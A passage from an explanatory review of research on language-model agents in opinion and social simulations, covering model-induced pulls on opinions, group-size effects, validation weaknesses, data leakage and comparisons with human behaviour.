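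Probine and colleagues warn that the pull may have several causes, including the models' training, the prompts and how the researchers measured opinions. Measurement is a particular concern because each agent's score came from the sentence in its prompt that stated its stance until the agent first posted. Posts are usually less blunt than prompt wording such as "completely opposed", so some of the early movement may reflect a change in wording rather than opinion. The scoring program was also less reliable for posts that expressed doubt about climate change than for strongly supportive ones.

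### A topic on which the model has no view

By contrast, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* that the Friedkin-Johnsen rule described agents' discussions fairly well for four of the five language models they tested, with Mistral Large as the exception. Groups of five agents discussed "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. Noah is fictional, which limits the influence of the language model's prior beliefs. On average, agents gave their first opinion between 2% and 18% of the weight.

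The two results are compatible, because a language model is less likely to pull agents towards a particular view of someone who doesn't exist. But the Noah discussions were also an easier test. The prompt instructed agents to "combine others' messages with your previous opinions", which is close to an averaging rule written in English. For five agents, the Friedkin-Johnsen equation has 25 adjustable numbers, and a 20-round discussion supplies only about 95 new opinions to fit. The reported errors measure how well the equation fits the same discussion used to set those numbers, which is easier than predicting a new one. He and colleagues also didn't include a shared pull in their equation, so we can't tell from their fit whether one was present.

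### Opinions that leave the starting range

Averaging rules keep opinions within their starting range, so a group whose opinions move outside that range is not only averaging. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* tested this with medical diagnosis. Three agents received the same list of symptoms and gave probabilities for several diseases. In each of the next five rounds, each agent saw its own previous answer and one other agent's, then answered again. In one discussion, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's first answer.

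With Llama 3.1, the probability of the correct disease moved more than 0.10 outside its starting range in 77% of discussions, compared with 23% for Qwen3 and 27% for gpt-oss. This gap depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.02 instead of 0.10, the share was about three quarters for all three models.

The proposed explanation is that each agent has a hidden "anchor", an opinion of its own that keeps pulling it back regardless of what others say. It works like the shared pull, except that b can differ between agents. To test this, the researchers estimated the anchors from two discussions of a case and used them to predict how opinions would change in a third. For Llama, anchors explained 44% of the variation in these changes, while the averaging rules explained about 5%. For gpt-oss, adding anchors made the predictions worse than guessing the average change. Anchors are therefore well supported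 for only one of the three models.

New arguments can also move agents outside their starting range, as in Mäs and Flache's model, so leaving it is not necessarily a sign of bias. But these agents all worked from the same symptoms, and the Llama groups settled on the right disease in only 43% of discussions, so better evidence probably doesn't explain their growing confidence.

### Can the model's bias split a group?

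These findings seem to contradict Piao and colleagues, who concluded that interaction, rather than the language model's inherent bias, caused their agents to polarize. Whether there is a contradiction depends on the kind of bias.

A pull towards one shared opinion cannot divide a group, because it adds the same amount, p × b, to everyone's next opinion. It moves the whole group to one side, while the differences between agents depend on the other terms. The test discussions are consistent with this. Adding the pull to the Friedkin-Johnsen rule greatly improved most predictions of the average opinion, but it made predictions of the variance 6% to 21% worse in all nine combinations. A shared pull could explain why Piao and colleagues' left-leaning camp was larger, but not why there were two camps.

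A pull that differs between personas could divide a group. Suppose half of the agents have personas that pull them towards +0.675 and the other half towards −0.675, with the same Llama weights as before. Even if everyone starts at 0 and hears equally from both sides, the two halves settle at about +0.60 and −0.60. A language model that exaggerates what partisans think would have this effect. Probine and colleagues could not have detected a difference in pull between personas, because their equation gives every agent the same b.

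Such a pull was probably not the whole cause, because one camp dominated when Piao and colleagues' agents couldn't choose their contacts. But the language model's bias may also have influenced whom the agents chose.

Two further experiments would help separate these causes. Researchers could run the same agents without any messages. Any division that still appeared would have to come from the personas and the language model. They could also replace the agents' choice of partner with a rule estimated from real users.

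### Bias in small and large groups

Even a precise measurement of one agent's bias may not predict what a group will do. Flint et al. showed this with a game in which two agents at a time each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five games. Nothing rewards the group as a whole for agreeing, but nearly all groups eventually settle on one word.

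GPT-4o agents started with almost no preference between the words "White" and "African", but the result became more predictable as groups grew:

| Number of agents | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, whichever word happens to come up first can quickly spread to everyone. In a large group, these chance effects average out, and a slight tendency in how agents respond to their past games decides the outcome every time. Groups can also reverse an individual agent's preference. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

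If debates work the same way, a simulation with 1,000 agents could produce the same result in every run and look reliable only because the language model's tendencies, rather than chance, determined the outcome. This is still a guess, since the game rewards agreement, unlike most political discussions. Flint et al. also simulated the large groups from a stored table of each model's choices instead of calling the model every time. However, the effect of group size persisted when agents gave short reasons for their choices.

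Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had the strongest tendencies of its own in all three studies that found such effects. It produced the two most striking figures, the 88% reduction in error and the 77% of discussions that left their starting range. The models in the first of these studies were also small, with four to eight billion parameters. Probine and colleagues suggest that newer training methods may make models respond more to the conversation, but three models are too few to show this. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026, so the strength of these tendencies in current models is unknown.

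### Replacing the rules in classic models

In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the rules of ten classic agent-based models with language models. The ten included Schelling's model of segregation and a bounded-confidence model of opinion. Each language-model agent had the same information and possible actions as an agent that followed the rule.

The researchers scored each run by how closely its outcomes matched the rule's average outcomes, with 1 as a perfect match. New runs of the rules themselves averaged 0.911 rather than 1 because of chance, and the three language models averaged between 0.885 and 0.900. In Schelling's model, everyone was content by step 12. When the agents also received a written description of their neighbourhood and considered factors such as the cost of moving, they reached the same segregated pattern at step 18.

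These scores show that language models can reproduce a rule's results when given only the information the rule uses. Because the scores compare the models with another simulation, they aren't evidence that people behave this way.

A second experiment started from Chicago's 2010 census map with 15% of households moved to random places. Language models then decided where households would go. The researchers measured segregation with the dissimilarity index, the share of one group that would have to move for both groups to be spread evenly. The index for Black and white residents rose from 0.716 to 0.782, a little over half the way back to the real figure of 0.835. But most households began in their real locations, and the researchers had added limits on movement to prevent "runaway sorting". Both would have helped keep the simulation close to the real map.

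### Believable is not the same as accurate

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interacted to simulate human behaviour. Subjective assessment was the main method of validation in 22 of them and the only method in 15. The researchers, paid raters or another language model judged whether the results seemed believable. Untrained people are poor at telling human text from generated text, and language models tend to favour their own output, so a good rating is weak evidence that the agents behave like people.

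About half of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed included some objective comparison with an outside source, which the reviewers see as progress on older agent-based models. But an objective comparison can still test the wrong behavior. To study how a feed changes opinions, for example, agents need to share posts, respond to what they see and choose whom to follow as people do, not just write posts in a realistic style. The review's search ended in March 2025, so it does not cover later studies.

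### Findings the model may have read

A simulation can also match human behaviour because the language model was trained on descriptions of it, which researchers call data leakage. Training data includes scientific papers as well as ordinary writing, so a familiar result may come from that data rather than from the simulated interaction.

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Many published experiments report that people often reject low offers. If language-model agents also reject them, their choices alone don't show whether the model has captured how people respond to unfairness or has recognized the game and repeated the usual result.

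Simulations of social media have the same problem. A language model's training data probably includes many descriptions of echo chambers, so a simulation may produce an echo chamber by imitating how people write about online politics. Larooij and Törnberg therefore consider leakage a serious risk when researchers validate a simulation by showing that it reproduces a well-known social pattern.

The model cannot look up an invented topic such as Noah's character, but it may still have learned how group discussions are supposed to develop. A stronger test is to change a known experiment so that the published result no longer applies. In the Ultimatum Game, for example, researchers could let the proposer keep their share after a rejection, then compare how much this changes the behaviour of agents and of newly recruited people. Another option is to predict something that happened after the model's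 training data ended, which Zhang and colleagues did for economic indices but not for a group discussion.

### Agents compared with people

The clearest comparison would put people and agents through the same discussion, with the same starting opinions, contacts and number of rounds. The comparisons described here follow only parts of this design, and their results are mixed.

Some studies of language-model agents repeat experiments already run on people. According to Larooij and Törnberg, Yang and colleagues tested the "herd effect" on Reddit, where early likes or dislikes influence later reactions, and found it stronger in language-model agents than in people. Chuang and colleagues reproduced the "wisdom of partisan crowds", in which people's beliefs move closer to the truth after they see the average belief of their own political group. That match is hard to interpret because agents in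 Chuang and colleagues' other experiments also moved towards the truth without interacting with anyone.

Zhang and colleagues' report compares hybrid simulations from HiSim with the course of real Twitter debates. Each simulation covered about a week of a debate and included 1,000 of its real participants. Language models played the 300 most influential users, and rules governed the rest. The table shows how closely the simulated average attitude followed the real one over time.

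| Debate | Best correlation with rules only | Best correlation with language models added |
|---|---|---|
| MeToo | 0.483 | 0.724 |
| Abortion | 0.733 | 0.758 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.448 | 0.605 |

Adding language models improved the correlation in all 15 comparisons (five opinion rules in each of three debates), possibly because the language models could read news reports that the researchers introduced during the simulation, while the rules take only numbers as input. The models' training data may also have included the public's reactions to these events, since all three debates received wide coverage.

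The language models matched the stances of individual users 90% to 97% of the time, but they may have been little better at identifying who disagreed than a rule that always guesses the most common stance. Their F1 score, which also depends on getting the less common stances right, was only 0.34 to 0.37. If nearly everyone in a debate was on the same side, always guessing that side would give a similar accuracy and an F1 score of about 0.32, assuming the score counts support, neutrality and opposition equally. Gu and colleagues similarly found that language models were at best modestly better than chance at predicting a user's new stance.

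Researchers could also fit Probine and colleagues' equation to human discussions and compare the weights. Existing results already allow a very rough comparison. The Groningen students moved about a fifth of the way towards a stranger whose opinion was 50 points from theirs, while the language-model agents gave their contacts' opinions a weight of 0.4% to 17% per round. This suggests that the agents were less easily influenced than people, the reverse of the Reddit result, where agents followed others too much. But a single encounter with a stranger differs in many ways from a round of posts, so the comparison doesn't prove that agents are influenced too little. Whether agents are more or less easily influenced than people may depend on the model and the task. If so, no single test could establish that they are realistic in general.

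### Too much detail or too little?

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, argue that more realistic agents would not solve the main problem, because a model is useful for what it leaves out. Their example is the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads:

share of people who adopt this year = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

F is the share of people who have already adopted the product, p is the influence of advertising, and q is the influence of other adopters. If p is 0.01, q is 0.15 and 20% of people have the product, another 3.2% will adopt it this year. If q doubles, the figure rises to 5.6%, so a researcher can see exactly what word of mouth contributes.

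Zeng and colleagues imagine replacing the equation with conversations between language-model agents, such as Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who distrusts it. Each step of the model represents a year, so one short conversation has to stand for a year of changing attitudes. If the agents can talk about anything, most of the text will be irrelevant. If they are prompted to discuss the product and decide within ten turns, they lose much of the spontaneity that justified using them. A prompt to count how many friends have adopted the product makes the conversation unnecessary. Stony must also stay cautious enough to remain the same character, yet be able to change over decades. The simulation also has no parameter like q that a researcher can adjust to find out why it produced a particular curve.

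This is a strong objection to using such agents to explain a group pattern, but researchers have more control than it suggests. Sarangi and colleagues removed their agents' record of past decisions, and Piao and colleagues removed their agents' choice of contacts. Both changes altered the results in informative ways. Researchers can also fit an equation afterwards to recover something like q, such as the weight on contacts' opinions. The effect of changing a prompt's wording is much harder to isolate, because the change may alter several tendencies at once.

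Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that an agent's convincing performance of a role doesn't show that it makes decisions as a person in that role would. They add that group outcomes depend on what a platform shows people, what it rewards and who gets to act when, as well as on conversation. If a simulation has no ranking system or moderation, a researcher can represent a change to them only as an instruction in a prompt.

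The results of simulations with simple rules can also depend on implementation details. In Axelrod's model, even the order in which agents acted affected the results. Li and Tao want researchers to state such details explicitly so that others can check whether the agents or the surrounding system produced a result.

### Uses that need less realism

Neither paper rejects language-model agents altogether. Zeng and colleagues recommend them for work in which wording matters and that doesn't require predicting a whole population, such as studying how people frame arguments, rehearsing negotiations and training students through role play. They rate the agents as weak tools for explanation but strong tools for helping a group of people reach a shared understanding.

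He and colleagues argue for a more ambitious use, proposing simulated discussions as data for studying theories of opinion because records of how people's opinions change over time are scarce. Such data could help researchers check their statistical methods before they recruit participants. The data cannot show which theory is true of people, because a theory that fits the simulated discussions may fit only the language model. Probine and colleagues, who also fitted classic rules to agents, advise against using agents in place of people without separate validation.

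Resemblance to people matters much less in networks whose members are language models, such as Chirper.ai, because an equation fitted to those agents describes the network's actual members. The shared pull could help operators predict which way a discussion will drift, but they would need to estimate it again whenever they changed the underlying model, since its strength and direction could change.
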